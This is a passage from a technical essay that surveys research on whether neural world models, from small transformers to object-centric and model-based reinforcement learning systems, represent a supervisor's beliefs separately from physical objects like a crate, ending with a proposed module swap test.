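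To predict well, the network must track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden states. A joint code tracks every combination of states. With five processes, each described by three numbers, this takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, which can vary in 242 dimensions because their sum is fixed. A factored code tracks each process separately. Each process's three numbers also have a fixed sum, so they can vary in two dimensions, and the five processes together need 10.

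The main network had four layers and an internal activity vector of 120 numbers. Before training, its activity needed about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance, but by the end it needed only 11. By the same measure, the joint code would have needed 135 dimensions and the factored code 10. The full joint code can't fit in a vector of 120 numbers, so the researchers also trained networks with vectors of up to 480. These still favoured the factored code.

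The network also represented the five processes in nearly separate directions. The researchers varied one process at a time, held the other four fixed, and counted how many dimensions of activity changed. The five counts added up to 14, but all the changes together spanned only 12 dimensions, so the subspaces shared some directions. The separation was already present at the input, where the network turns each token into a vector. The learned vectors used about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode the five sets of symbols separately.

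### What conditional independence means

The processes in this first experiment never affected each other, but a factored code can also be exact when they do. The requirement is conditional independence: once the network has seen a token, it can update its estimate of each process without consulting its estimates of the others. In Shai and colleagues' notation, the update for token x breaks into a product:

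T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾

Each T on the right updates one process. The network's starting estimates must also be independent. When the researchers linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the symbols from those before it, this condition still held. The network again needed only about 10 dimensions.

They then broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. If half the tokens are random, a token that looks very unlikely given what the network knows about the first process is probably one of them, so it is poor evidence about the second process. The estimates of the two processes can therefore no longer be updated separately without losing information.

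At every noise level, the transformer settled into roughly the 10-dimensional factored code within the first few hundred training steps. It stayed close to that code when noise was low, but when noise was high, its representation later spread into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. This is the paper's strongest evidence for a built-in preference for the factored code, because that code appeared first even when it made predictions worse.

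Older kinds of network were also closer to the factored code than to the joint one, but the tendency was weaker. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, also needed about 10 dimensions, but it needed about 16 when its memory was doubled to 64 numbers. LSTMs, a more elaborate type of recurrent network, spread their activity over extra dimensions even at the smaller size.

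### Why minds tend to break the condition

People's beliefs are usually about things that the rest of the model also represents, so the two are correlated. As an invented example, suppose the robot returns to a storeroom where the crate is equally likely to be on shelf A or shelf B. The supervisor has looked more recently, and her belief about the crate's position is correct with probability 0.9. The robot then sees her walk to shelf A to fetch the crate.

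A joint code assigns a probability of 0.45 to "crate on A, she believes A", 0.45 to "crate on B, she believes B", and 0.05 to each of the two cases in which her belief is wrong. When she walks to A, the robot rules out both cases in which she believes B. The remaining cases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, so the probability that the crate is on A rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

A factored code has only two separate estimates, one for the crate and one for her belief, each at 0.5. Her walk moves the estimate of her belief to A. The estimate for the crate stays at 0.5, because nothing in the code connects the two. The average information lost about the crate's position is

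1 − (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

This is the mutual information between her belief and the crate's position. Shai and colleagues use the same quantity to measure the correlation that a factored code discards. The crate's position carries only one bit of information, so the factored code loses more than half of what there is to know about it. Training on prediction would therefore push the network away from a strict split whenever people's behaviour is useful evidence about objects.

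An engineer can still read both estimates from the joint code. For example, adding the two entries with the crate on A gives the probability that it is there. But the code needs a third dimension for the correlation, and that dimension belongs to neither s nor z.

The network could also avoid the loss by storing two different variables, the supervisor's belief and whether she is right. In the example these are independent, so two dimensions are enough. When she walks to A, the network's estimate of her belief moves to A, its probability that she is right stays at 0.9, and together they put the crate on A with probability 0.9. The predictions are perfect and the code is fully factored, but it doesn't store the crate's location separately. If an engineer changed only the stored belief from A to B, the crate's predicted location would change too.

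The correlation arises because the robot missed the supervisor's last look at the shelf. If the robot sees everything that passes between her and the room, both the picture o and the button press u, it can update its estimates of the storeroom and her mind separately, because in the earlier formula for the split the storeroom's factors don't contain z and her mind's factors don't contain s. A factored code can then be exact, provided the two estimates were independent to begin with. If the picture is hidden, the robot has to sum the formula's product over every picture she might have seen, and a sum of products is usually not itself a product.

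### Networks that predict interacting agents

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any two simple machines that respond to each other's outputs, then tests it on transformers. In one experiment, a transformer learned to predict the full exchange between two such machines. A linear probe could read the transformer's estimate of each machine's hidden state almost perfectly.

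The researchers also replaced one estimate at a time with the estimate from a different sequence. This is a form of interchange intervention, which Shai and colleagues had not used. The network's next prediction moved about 98% of the way from its original value to the value implied by the new estimate. The effect was weaker for some other pairs of machines.

Factoring saved more dimensions as the number of machines grew. In a version of the game "telephone", where each machine passes its output to the next, a factored code for five machines needs 40 dimensions, 8 per machine, while a joint code needs 9⁵ − 1, or 59,048. With three to five machines, the number of dimensions that carried most of the variance in the networks was within one of the factored prediction.

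In another set of experiments, the exact factored code had 8 dimensions when everything was visible. Hiding one machine's outputs made the ideal code entangled and raised its size to about 22 dimensions. With everything visible, the trained networks used about 16 dimensions on average, more than the theory requires. They used about 27 when outputs were hidden, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. The supervisor's case is similar, because a robot rarely has a full record of what the people around it have seen.

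These experiments don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the data came as sequences, which carry more information than isolated samples, and the networks had inductive biases. The experiments show that small transformers tend to track independent or nearly independent processes separately. None of the processes had beliefs about another, and the "agents" in Ehrlich and colleagues' work are small automata that react to symbols. The researchers say it is still open which factored code a transformer will learn when several fit.

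Shai and colleagues expect the tendency to matter more in large models, because a model of a world with many parts could not fit a joint code into its limited internal space. This is a good reason to expect large models to use parts of some kind, but a weaker reason to expect one of those parts to be the human component, because a model needs only one extra dimension to keep a single correlation between a person and a crate.

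### The claim that learned representations are fractured

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, proposing that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled when things that should be independent interfere with each other.

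Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some of these came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from each generation. The researchers trained a second network, with the same structure but new random weights, to copy the picture from a network that draws a skull, and the copy looked the same.

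Inside the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate neurons handled features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing a single weight could make the mouth taller or shorter while keeping the skull intact. In the copy, the neurons showed irregular patches, symmetry appeared only at the final output, and changing any weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the copy might hold the same clean features in a rotated form, like p and q, but the disorder remained when they looked at it in other coordinates and moved its weights in random directions.

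Kumar and colleagues also give an example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. It seemed to use different methods of addition for different things. They accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fractures could remain inside these models without affecting their answers.

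If they are right, a network might have no single human component. It might predict supervisors with one mechanism, characters in stories with another and poker players with a third, each mixed with facts about the usual setting. An engineer who found and removed the mechanism for supervisors would leave the other two in place. Good predictions would not reveal that the mechanisms were separate. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can agree on every observation and still differ when someone intervenes.

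But the skull is limited evidence about world models. The copying network was trained on one fixed picture, so the mouth never varied independently of the rest of the skull, and nothing in its data marked the mouth as a separate part. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, the five processes varied freely, and the network did separate them. The two groups also measured different things. Kumar and colleagues mostly examined single neurons and weights, while Shai and colleagues measured the overall geometry of activity. A network could keep its estimates in separate directions and still compute them in a disorganized way.

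Newer work suggests that ordinary training sometimes misses better-organised solutions. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second, smaller network trained to compress the main network's activity, while the main network is trained to do its task and keep that activity easy to compress. On a butterfly picture from Picbreeder, this produced visibly more regular neurons. Transformers learning modular division often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the best version of the compression pressure, they learned to solve new ones in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

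Even so, a network that is easy to compress does not necessarily represent people and things separately. If the supervisor's belief matches the crate's position 90% of the time, the network can compress the two by storing a single number for both and ignoring the cases in which she is wrong.

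## Do models that divide scenes into objects treat people differently from things?

Designers can build some separation between people and things into a network's structure, most commonly by giving each object its own part of the code. Object-centric models represent a scene as a set of vectors called object slots, ideally one for each object. If a camera covered the whole storeroom, such a model would have a slot for the crate and another for the supervisor. These slots would separate her body from the crate, but might not separate her beliefs about the crate from the facts about it.

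### How a slot comes to hold one object

Most of these models build on Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and others introduced in 2020. Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, use a video version of it for robot planning. A vision network first turns the frame into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one patch of the image. The model then scores how well every slot matches every patch and turns the scores into weights:

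weight of slot n on patch p = exp(score of n on p) / Σₘ exp(score of m on p)

The sum runs over all slots, so the weights on each patch add up to 1, and one slot's share of a patch can grow only if other slots' shares shrink. For example, if there are two slots and a patch of the crate scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, the first slot gets 88% of the patch. The model then updates each slot using the weighted average of its patches, which tends to make the slot match those patches better. If the scores in the next round are 4 and 0, the first slot's share rises to 98%.

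A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture belongs, then combines them into one frame. Training reduces the difference between this frame and the real one.

In 2022, Ziyi Wu and others added prediction with SlotFormer, in which a transformer predicts the next slots from earlier ones. The predictor in Slot-MPC also receives the robot's actions, and its loss ties it to the video in two ways:

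loss = λ₁ ‖predicted frame − real frame‖² + λ₂ ‖predicted slots − slots of the real frame‖²

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each error counts. Neither error term distinguishes people from crates. The model gives a person a slot, as it does a crate, because one slot is an efficient way to redraw that region of the image.

### Training on blocks, shapes and kettles

Recent models add structure to the slots, but almost none of it concerns minds. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, divide each slot in two. One part, c, holds constant properties such as colour and mass, and the other, d, holds changing ones such as position and speed. Their model, FIOC-WM, predicts the next value of d for object i as

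dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

plus noise, where a is the robot's action and the sum covers only the objects that are interacting with i at that moment. On a set of simulated household tasks, the robot succeeded 81% of the time, and 70% of the time when objects had unfamiliar combinations of properties. When the researchers linked every object to every other instead of learning which ones interact, success fell to 63% and 52%. Removing the split between c and d cost only 4 and 6 points. The training scenes contained coloured shapes, robot arms and household objects. A robot arm does pursue a goal, but it is the learner's own arm, and the model receives its actions as input.

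*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) adds a network that estimates which objects matter for the robot's next decision and gives them more weight. ("Causality" here means this kind of dependence, not causal inference.) The system outperformed earlier ones on tasks in which a simulated robot moves among targets and obstacles, none of which have beliefs. The model sorts things by how the image changes, so it reserves one vector for whatever stays fixed in the picture. That vector includes both the layout of the room and the body of the robot making the decisions.

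*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach a model how objects affect each other. During training, it hides everything about a chosen object after the first frame, and the model must infer that object's path from the other objects. On CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding shapes, this raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 48% to 69%. Hiding too much can lower accuracy, though. With a different vision encoder, hiding two of the seven object slots raised it from 41% to 60%, but hiding four lowered it to 34%. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, the model succeeded 89% of the time. A model that used every image patch reached 91%, but needed about a hundred times as many numbers to describe the scene and took over eight times as long to plan.

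Some of the benefit of hiding objects may come from compensating for poor slots. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) found that planning success on Push-T rose with how cleanly the slots separated the objects, with a correlation of 0.96, before levelling off. With clean slots, a model succeeded 84.7% of the time without hiding objects or using readings of the robot's own position. The full Causal-JEPA recipe, which uses both, reached 85.3%. The researchers didn't test the CLEVRER questions, so hiding objects may still help there. Both studies used scenes of shapes and blocks, so neither shows what happens when a scene contains someone with beliefs.

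Hiding objects could even make a split harder if people were in the scene. If the crate were hidden, the model would learn to infer the crate's position from where the supervisor walks, so changing her path in the model might also move the predicted crate. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues say that the links their method learns are useful for prediction but need not be causal.

### When slots act as one shared code

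A model can have slots and still fail to separate objects. *HCLSM* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) trained a model on Push-T videos, using 32 slots for a scene with three objects. When the model was trained to predict from the start, the slots didn't specialise, and it used all 32 together as one joint code. According to the paper, this happened because a joint code is easier to predict than separate objects.

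To fix this, they spent the first 40% of training only on redrawing the image, so that each slot had to represent a region, and added prediction afterwards. Different slots did then represent different regions, but each object was still spread across about ten slots. The component meant to learn which objects affect which found no links. Prediction error also rose from 0.002 to 0.008, although the two errors are hard to compare because the model predicts its own codes, and a lower error may only mean that the codes were simpler.

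This seems to conflict with the results of Shai and colleagues, whose small transformers learned factored codes without help. This may be because those transformers had to predict fixed tokens, while the HCLSM model could change its prediction targets to make them easier. The evidence from HCLSM is limited, since only two of the four training runs survived, but it is still a good reason to test a model's slots with interventions before assuming that each one represents a separate thing.

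### Where would the supervisor's belief go?

Suppose the slots work perfectly, with one for the supervisor and one for the crate. A colleague moves the crate from shelf A to shelf B. In one video the supervisor watches this happen, and in another she is looking at her phone. A minute later, both videos show exactly the same picture, with the crate on B and the supervisor at her desk, but she believes the crate is on B in the first video and on A in the second.

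Storing this difference doesn't help the model reconstruct the current frame. It does help the model predict later frames, but only if the training clips are long enough to include both the move and her eventual response.

Networks can learn to keep track of things that are out of sight. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained three kinds of small network on 900 simulated sequences in which objects moved freely, collided or were temporarily hidden. The networks received data about the objects, not images, and predicted the next eight frames from the first eight. When the researchers suppressed the internal directions associated with hidden objects, predictions got worse while objects were hidden. Suppressing some of the comparison directions also made predictions worse, so the effect was not clearly specific to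 the hidden-object directions.

But a hidden ball usually comes back into view, and its position then shows whether the model's estimate was right. The supervisor's belief can't be observed directly, so the model's estimate of it can only be tested against what she does, which also depends on what she wants.

Even if the model did store her belief, it might not store it in her slot. A belief about a crate involves both the person's slot and the crate's. If three people work with ten crates, there are 30 beliefs about where crates are but only 13 slots for the people and crates. The model could record in the crate's slot that the crate moved while she wasn't looking, and use this later to predict where she will walk. This would predict just as well as storing the belief in her slot, so the data alone would not determine which arrangement the network learns, which is the identifiability problem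 again. An engineer who removed her slot would then leave part of the human component in the crate's slot.

FIOC-WM's equation could represent her belief if d included that belief and the crate "interacted" with her whenever she looked at it. The interaction would then depend on her line of sight instead of contact. But nothing in videos of robot arms and kettles would train the model to do this.

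### A hidden action for each moving thing

Latent-action models come somewhat closer to representing people as agents, because they infer a hidden cause for what happens next. They learn from videos without action labels. An inverse model compares two successive frames and summarises the change in a short code, the latent action. A forward model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Designers limit how much information the code can hold so that it can't copy the second frame. The code therefore tends to hold what can't be predicted from the first frame alone, such as which way someone turned.

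Many such models use one code for the entire scene, which becomes unwieldy when several people act at once. If three people can each do five things, the code has to distinguish 125 combinations. FLAM, the model in *Factored Latent Action World Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), infers a separate code for each slot:

codeᵢ = inverse(all slots now, slot i next)

predicted slot i = forward(all slots now, codeᵢ)

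FLAM uses the same two networks for every slot, so they only need to learn the five actions once. In a grid world with four independent agents, it scored 0.91 out of 1 on how exclusively each slot corresponded to one agent, compared with 0.81 and 0.85 for two other slot-based models. Unlike HCLSM, FLAM learned its slots and predictions together. The restriction to one code per slot seems to matter, because when the researchers let the model use all the slots' changes and codes for every slot, it tended to put several agents in the same slot.

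Wang and colleagues also trained FLAM on driving videos that include pedestrians, so its training data contained people with real goals and beliefs. It predicted the videos more accurately than rival models did. But the researchers measured the quality of the predicted images and, in the grid world, how well slots matched bodies and their positions. A model can do well on both measures without representing what anyone believes.

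A model may not separate agents who act alike but think differently. In another experiment, the researchers made two of the four agents always move identically and gave the model only three slots. The model put the matching pair in a single slot. Similarly, a model short of slots might merge two supervisors who always press the same button, even if one checks the crate and the other just copies her.

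*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that infers a separate action for each of many "particles" in real videos. Each particle has a position, size, depth, transparency and appearance. The model also learns a rule for how likely each particle is to take each action next. This rule resembles the agent channel, which predicts what a person will do, except that it depends on what the model has observed rather than what the person has observed. If someone moved the crate without the supervisor seeing, the rule might predict that she would go straight to its new shelf, unless the model had also learned to track what she missed.

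Even the true action is hard to recover from video. In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) note that different physical changes can look the same on camera, and that different mixtures of deliberate action and outside influence can cause the same physical change. A crate might slide because someone pushed it or because the floor tilted. They conclude that video alone is not generally enough to identify the action, and they use 32 labelled recordings to connect their codes to real actions. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) notes that in everyday footage it isn't even clear what should count as an action.

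The term "agent state" can also mislead. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a compact description of the agent's physical state, separated from the background and the agent's appearance. This description doesn't include what the agent knows or wants.

Inferring a person's beliefs and goals from an action takes a further step, because different beliefs and goals can lead to the same walk. A belief can also change before the person acts on it. The supervisor's belief changes when she sees the camera picture, but she may be sitting still at that moment, so the inverse model has no change to summarise. When she later gets up, the code describes her walk but not the belief that led to it.

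### Tests of physics and psychology

Researchers can also test what a video model has learned without looking inside it. They borrow a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at events they don't expect, such as a ball passing through a wall. For a video model, surprise means prediction error, which *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measures as the distance between the model's predicted representation of the next frames and its representation of the actual frames. A model that has learned some physics should have a larger error on an impossible video than on a matching possible one. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) measures error only where and when the violation is visible, because an error averaged over a whole video may come from something unrelated elsewhere in the scene.

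Models have done poorly on the physical tests. IntPhys 2, from 2025, covers principles such as objects continuing to exist when hidden and not passing through each other. *Embodied AI Agents* reports that models often performed at chance on the complex cases in IntPhys 2, while people were nearly perfect.

Two benchmarks from 2021 apply the same method to psychology. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, by Kanishk Gandhi and others, a simple shape repeatedly moves to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. If the shape has a goal, it should go to the same object rather than the old location. AGENT, by Tianmin Shu and others, uses 3D animations to test, for example, whether a model expects an agent to take an efficient route around an obstacle. Both benchmarks concern goals, preferences and the effort actions take, so a model could do well on them without representing a false belief.

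Newer tests use richer social scenes. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns thirty classic psychology experiments into prompts for video generators. In one, a girl cries beside a dropped ice cream with a woman nearby. A second AI model then judges whether what happens next in the video makes social sense. *SVBench* found a clear gap between how plausible the videos looked and how well they captured social reasoning. But its main test uses only the fifteen experiments that fit into clips of five to ten seconds, which leaves out all five on mental states. One of these is the Sally-Anne test, which poses the same problem as the supervisor and the moved crate. In it, a child must say where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away.

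*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out goals from movement. Its 500 animations show two shapes that help, hinder, chase or ignore each other among obstacles. People identified the shapes' goals 78% of the time and their relationship 89% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, did worse, as did a neural network trained on the animations. The network got the relationship wrong in every scene where the shapes competed for an object. In these scenes the two shapes often pull on the same object and move together, so a model that relies on motion can mistake competition for cooperation.

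These results don't show whether models are better at physics or psychology, because the two kinds of tests used different models and their tasks differ in difficulty. Newer models may do better on both.

The most accurate model in the animation study, SIMPLE, models minds and physics separately. A planner chooses the shapes' actions based on their goals and beliefs, and a physics engine works out the resulting movements. To interpret a video, SIMPLE generates guesses about each shape's goal, strength and attitude to the other, simulates what would follow, and keeps the guesses whose simulated paths best match the video. Its accuracy on goals was statistically indistinguishable from people's in three of the four kinds of scene, but in competitive scenes it was 59%, compared with 76% for people. A version without the physics engine was less accurate overall, partly because the same movement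 can suggest different goals depending on how heavy an object is or what is in the way. SIMPLE's designers built in the division between planner and physics engine rather than having the model learn it from video.

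## Does giving people their own module in model-based reinforcement learning separate them?

A designer could create two untrained networks, one for people and one for everything else, and train them, rather than writing a planner and a physics engine by hand as in SIMPLE. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning have built many systems like this. So far, their results suggest that what each network learns depends more on the training data and objective than on the designer's labels.

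### Planning and practising inside a model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience which actions bring reward. A model-based system also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and uses these predictions to choose better actions.

One way to use them is to plan. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that tries 256 sequences of 32 actions in the model and adds up the predicted reward for each. It keeps the best 32 sequences and draws new ones that resemble them. After four rounds, the system carries out 16 actions and plans again. Dreamer, a widely used family of systems by Danijar Hafner and others, instead generates imaginary sequences of states and rewards and trains its decision-making network on them.

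Both approaches need a network that predicts reward. In the storeroom, the reward is the supervisor's approval, so the reward predictor is already a model of her, even if nobody designed it as one.

### Folding people in or predicting them separately

The simplest way to handle another agent is to treat it as part of the transition function, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the system's own action. According to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), most existing world models do this. Even some systems designed for teams do it, such as *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), in which each agent has its own world model that learns from that agent's observations, its actions, and the messages it receives from the others.

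If u is the supervisor's button press, and we assume for simplicity that it depends only on the state of the storeroom, a folded model learns

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · P(s′ | s, a, u)

Suppose she approves 90% of the crates on shelf B, and the conveyor removes 95% of the crates she approves and none of the others. The folded model learns only that a crate on B will disappear with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. If a stricter supervisor who approves 60% takes over, the true probability drops to 57%. The model then has to relearn what happens to crates, although the conveyor hasn't changed.

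The alternative is to learn the two factors separately. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a "teammate predictor" that infers the other agents' actions from the history of one agent's internal states. With a predictor like this, only the 90% would need to change. But this predictor uses the same internal states that the rest of the model uses to predict the environment, so those states can still mix the two kinds of information.

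### Sorting by control and reward

Some methods divide the internal state itself, but they divide it by what the system can control or what affects its reward. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, use control. If c is the part that the system's actions can change and n is the part they can't, the model assumes

c′ ~ P(c′ | c, a)

n′ ~ P(n′ | n)

Separate networks predict c and n, and a third stores whatever stays fixed in the picture. To get the right information into c, training also requires a small network to work out the system's action from two successive values of c. In driving tasks, the system predicts n several steps ahead before it acts, which helps it avoid other cars.

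The supervisor doesn't fit into n, because her beliefs depend on what the robot does with the crate and the camera. A model of this form could predict her reactions only by storing them in c, along with the crate. The next version, Iso-Dream++, described in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), adds a learned gate that lets c influence n at certain moments, because drivers slow down when another car moves into their lane. On a simulated highway, a car with the gate overtook slow traffic, while a car without it tended to stay behind.

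With the gate, the supervisor could go into n, but many physical things would go there too. In one of the researchers' own examples, a desktop hockey game, n contains both the opponent and the puck. The other part, c, is just as mixed. In the driving experiments, it mostly held mountains and trees, because steering moves the camera and so changes how they look.

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) also considers reward. (An MDP is a POMDP whose state is fully visible.) In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and affects the reward. Its movement scares away a bird, so the bird is controllable but irrelevant to the reward. The weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither relevant nor controllable. The system chooses actions using only things that are both controllable and relevant, such as the curtain. It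 can ignore the weather because opening the curtain is best in any weather.

This scheme puts the supervisor in the same part of the model as the crate. The robot can influence what she believes, and her approval is the reward, so she belongs in the part that the system keeps. She cannot go in the uncontrollable part, because it may contain only things that neither influence the controllable part nor respond to it.

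The same four categories can also separate her from the crate. IFactor, the method in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), lets the categories influence each other. It treats something as controllable only if the system's last action affects it directly. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, IFactor put the cart's position in one category and the pole's angle in another, because a push moves the cart immediately but tilts the pole one step later. In the paper's driving example, other vehicles are in the same category as the weather.

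The supervisor would probably join them there. The robot's gripper moves the crate immediately, but she learns about it only later, through the camera. This delay separates her from the crate, so a box that starts sliding a moment after the robot nudges its neighbour would end up in her block. IFactor has a proof that it recovers each block under certain conditions. On artificial data with known answers, the recovered blocks matched the true ones with an R² of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the proof doesn't guarantee that variables within a block are separated, so her block could still mix her beliefs with the weather.

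Sorting by reward can also misclassify the supervisor's beliefs. In one of the IFactor experiments, a robot had to turn a screen green by pressing a button. The method classified the screen's colour as irrelevant to the reward, because the colour added no information about the reward beyond the fact that the arm had pressed the button. Similarly, if the supervisor is always right, her belief adds nothing to a prediction of reward that already uses the crate's position. The method might then ignore her belief when choosing actions, even though her belief makes her press approve.

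*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses only the controllable part for control. Its division works for background clutter, but it can't capture uncontrollable things that interfere directly with the task, such as something blocking the view. A supervisor also interferes directly with the task whenever she rejects a crate.

### Networks built to model someone else

Other researchers have given people their own network. An early example is ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and others introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). Its "character net" summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes. The "mental state net" combines that summary with what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The "prediction net" uses the outputs of both nets and the current state of the world to predict the agent's behaviour.

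If we trained ToMnet on supervisors, its character summary might record that one of them is strict, and its mental state summary might record that she last saw the crate on shelf A. We could swap one supervisor's summaries for another's without retraining. But ToMnet predicts what agents do, not how crates and conveyors behave, so we can't use it to learn whether a system that predicts both would represent agents and objects separately.

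Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied how much a model of people helps in an environment based on Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. They trained a simple model to imitate human play. Agents designed to play with this model did much better with it than agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves. The advantage was smaller with real people. A planning algorithm also benefited from a human model, but only if it had the exact model controlling its partner, even though the rules of the kitchen never changed.

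Newer systems therefore try to identify their partner's type. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) clusters partners' strategies and trains an agent to cooperate with each cluster. During play, the agent estimates its partner's type using the fixed-share method, which allows for partners who change strategy.

Fixed-share gives each type a weight, raises the weights of types that predicted the partner's last action well, and then redistributes a little weight to every type. Suppose the types are "careful" and "hasty", and the partner has been careful for so long that the weight on "hasty" would be one in a billion without redistribution. If the partner then turns hasty, and each new action is nine times as likely under "hasty", that type takes ten actions to overtake "careful". If the method spreads 5% of the weight evenly after each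 action, "hasty" never falls below 2.5% and overtakes "careful" after two actions. This lets the agent adapt to a new partner without relearning how the kitchen works, but only if the partner resembles one of the types it trained with.

*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes almost exactly this split, dividing Dreamer's internal state into an environment part and a teammate part. One decoder must reconstruct the camera image from the environment part alone, and another must predict the teammate's next action from the teammate part alone. The paper suggests ways to test whether this separates social from physical dynamics, but it reports no results.

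This design may not be enough. If the teammate is a supervisor who is nearly always right, the teammate part could hold a second copy of the crate's position instead of her belief about it, and still predict her well until she made a mistake. Nothing in the objective pushes the network to encode her belief instead.

Agents can also develop partner models without a dedicated module, as the title of *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) indicates. The paper's agents have a memory but no separate network for their partners. Leaving out the person module therefore doesn't guarantee that a system has no model of people.

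### The swap test

One direct way to test whether a person module is separate is to replace it. Designers would train the robot with one supervisor, then swap her module for one trained on a different supervisor, leaving the physics module unchanged. They would run the combined system on recordings of the second supervisor and measure its errors in predicting her button presses and in predicting what happens to the crates. If the modules are separate, both errors should be about as small as in a system trained with the second supervisor from the start.

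Two training runs can store the same crate position in different ways, like the rotated variables p and q, so in this test a person module from one run might incorrectly decode the signals of a physics module from another. Designers could avoid this by training all the person modules with the same physics module, keeping its weights fixed. They could also have the modules exchange only camera pictures and button presses. As a control, they could swap in a second module trained on the same supervisor. Because the person would be unchanged, any extra error would come from mismatched codes.

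No published study appears to have run this test with learned models of people. The closest, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026), tested the physical half. A model trained on recordings of several agents may confuse their intentions with physics. For example, it may learn that a car accelerates because the car beside it moves, when both are responding to a green light. Ghosh trained models to predict the next state from the recent states and actions of all the agents, then froze the models and replaced the agents' decision rules with others, including random and adversarial ones.

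The training recordings came from three simulated tasks: opening two doors in order, navigating without collisions, and passing each other in a narrow corridor. Ghosh mixed random actions into expert behaviour:

P(action) = (1 − σ) · P(expert action) + σ · P(random action)

As σ increased, the models' errors with the adversarial agents fell in all three tasks, by up to a factor of 100 in navigation. Ghosh also proves an upper bound on this kind of error that is inversely proportional to the square root of σ, so raising σ from 0.01 to 0.99 makes the bound about ten times smaller.

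The variety in the data mattered more than the structure of the model. Most of the models included a map of which variables affect which, estimated from the recordings. Models with better maps made better predictions, but this relationship disappeared once Ghosh accounted for σ, and a model without a map did just as well on the same data. The map did help when agents saw only part of the state, cutting the error roughly in half in a stretched version of the two-door room.

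This is good evidence that a model can learn physics that still applies when the agents change. But the agents were simulated, and the model received their actions as input instead of predicting them, so Ghosh had no person module to swap. The improvement also depended on keeping the same surroundings. When Ghosh rearranged the rooms, error was a median of 1.9 times its level in the original layout at the lowest σ and 5.3 times at the highest.

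The Overcooked planner partly covers the other half, because a mismatched human model removed its advantage, but Carroll and colleagues measured how well the agents played rather than how accurately they predicted. In one experiment in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents*, the researchers replace a partner that is faster at one task with one that is faster at the other, halfway through an episode. They then measure soup production and changes in the agent's internal activity. The experiment changes the partner but leaves the network's model of the partner to adapt by itself.

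Iso-Dream++ comes close to testing this by changing how the world looks while keeping the other drivers the same. Pan and colleagues trained it to drive by day, then reused its network for other vehicles when training it to drive at night. It learned night driving considerably better with the reused network than without it, while an older Dreamer model gained little from its own daytime training. But the reused network kept learning at night, so it didn't have to work unchanged with the new parts.

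### How one module ends up doing the other's work

Leakage occurs when one module stores information that belongs in another. It's a natural result of joint training, which usually rewards accurate predictions regardless of which module they come from.

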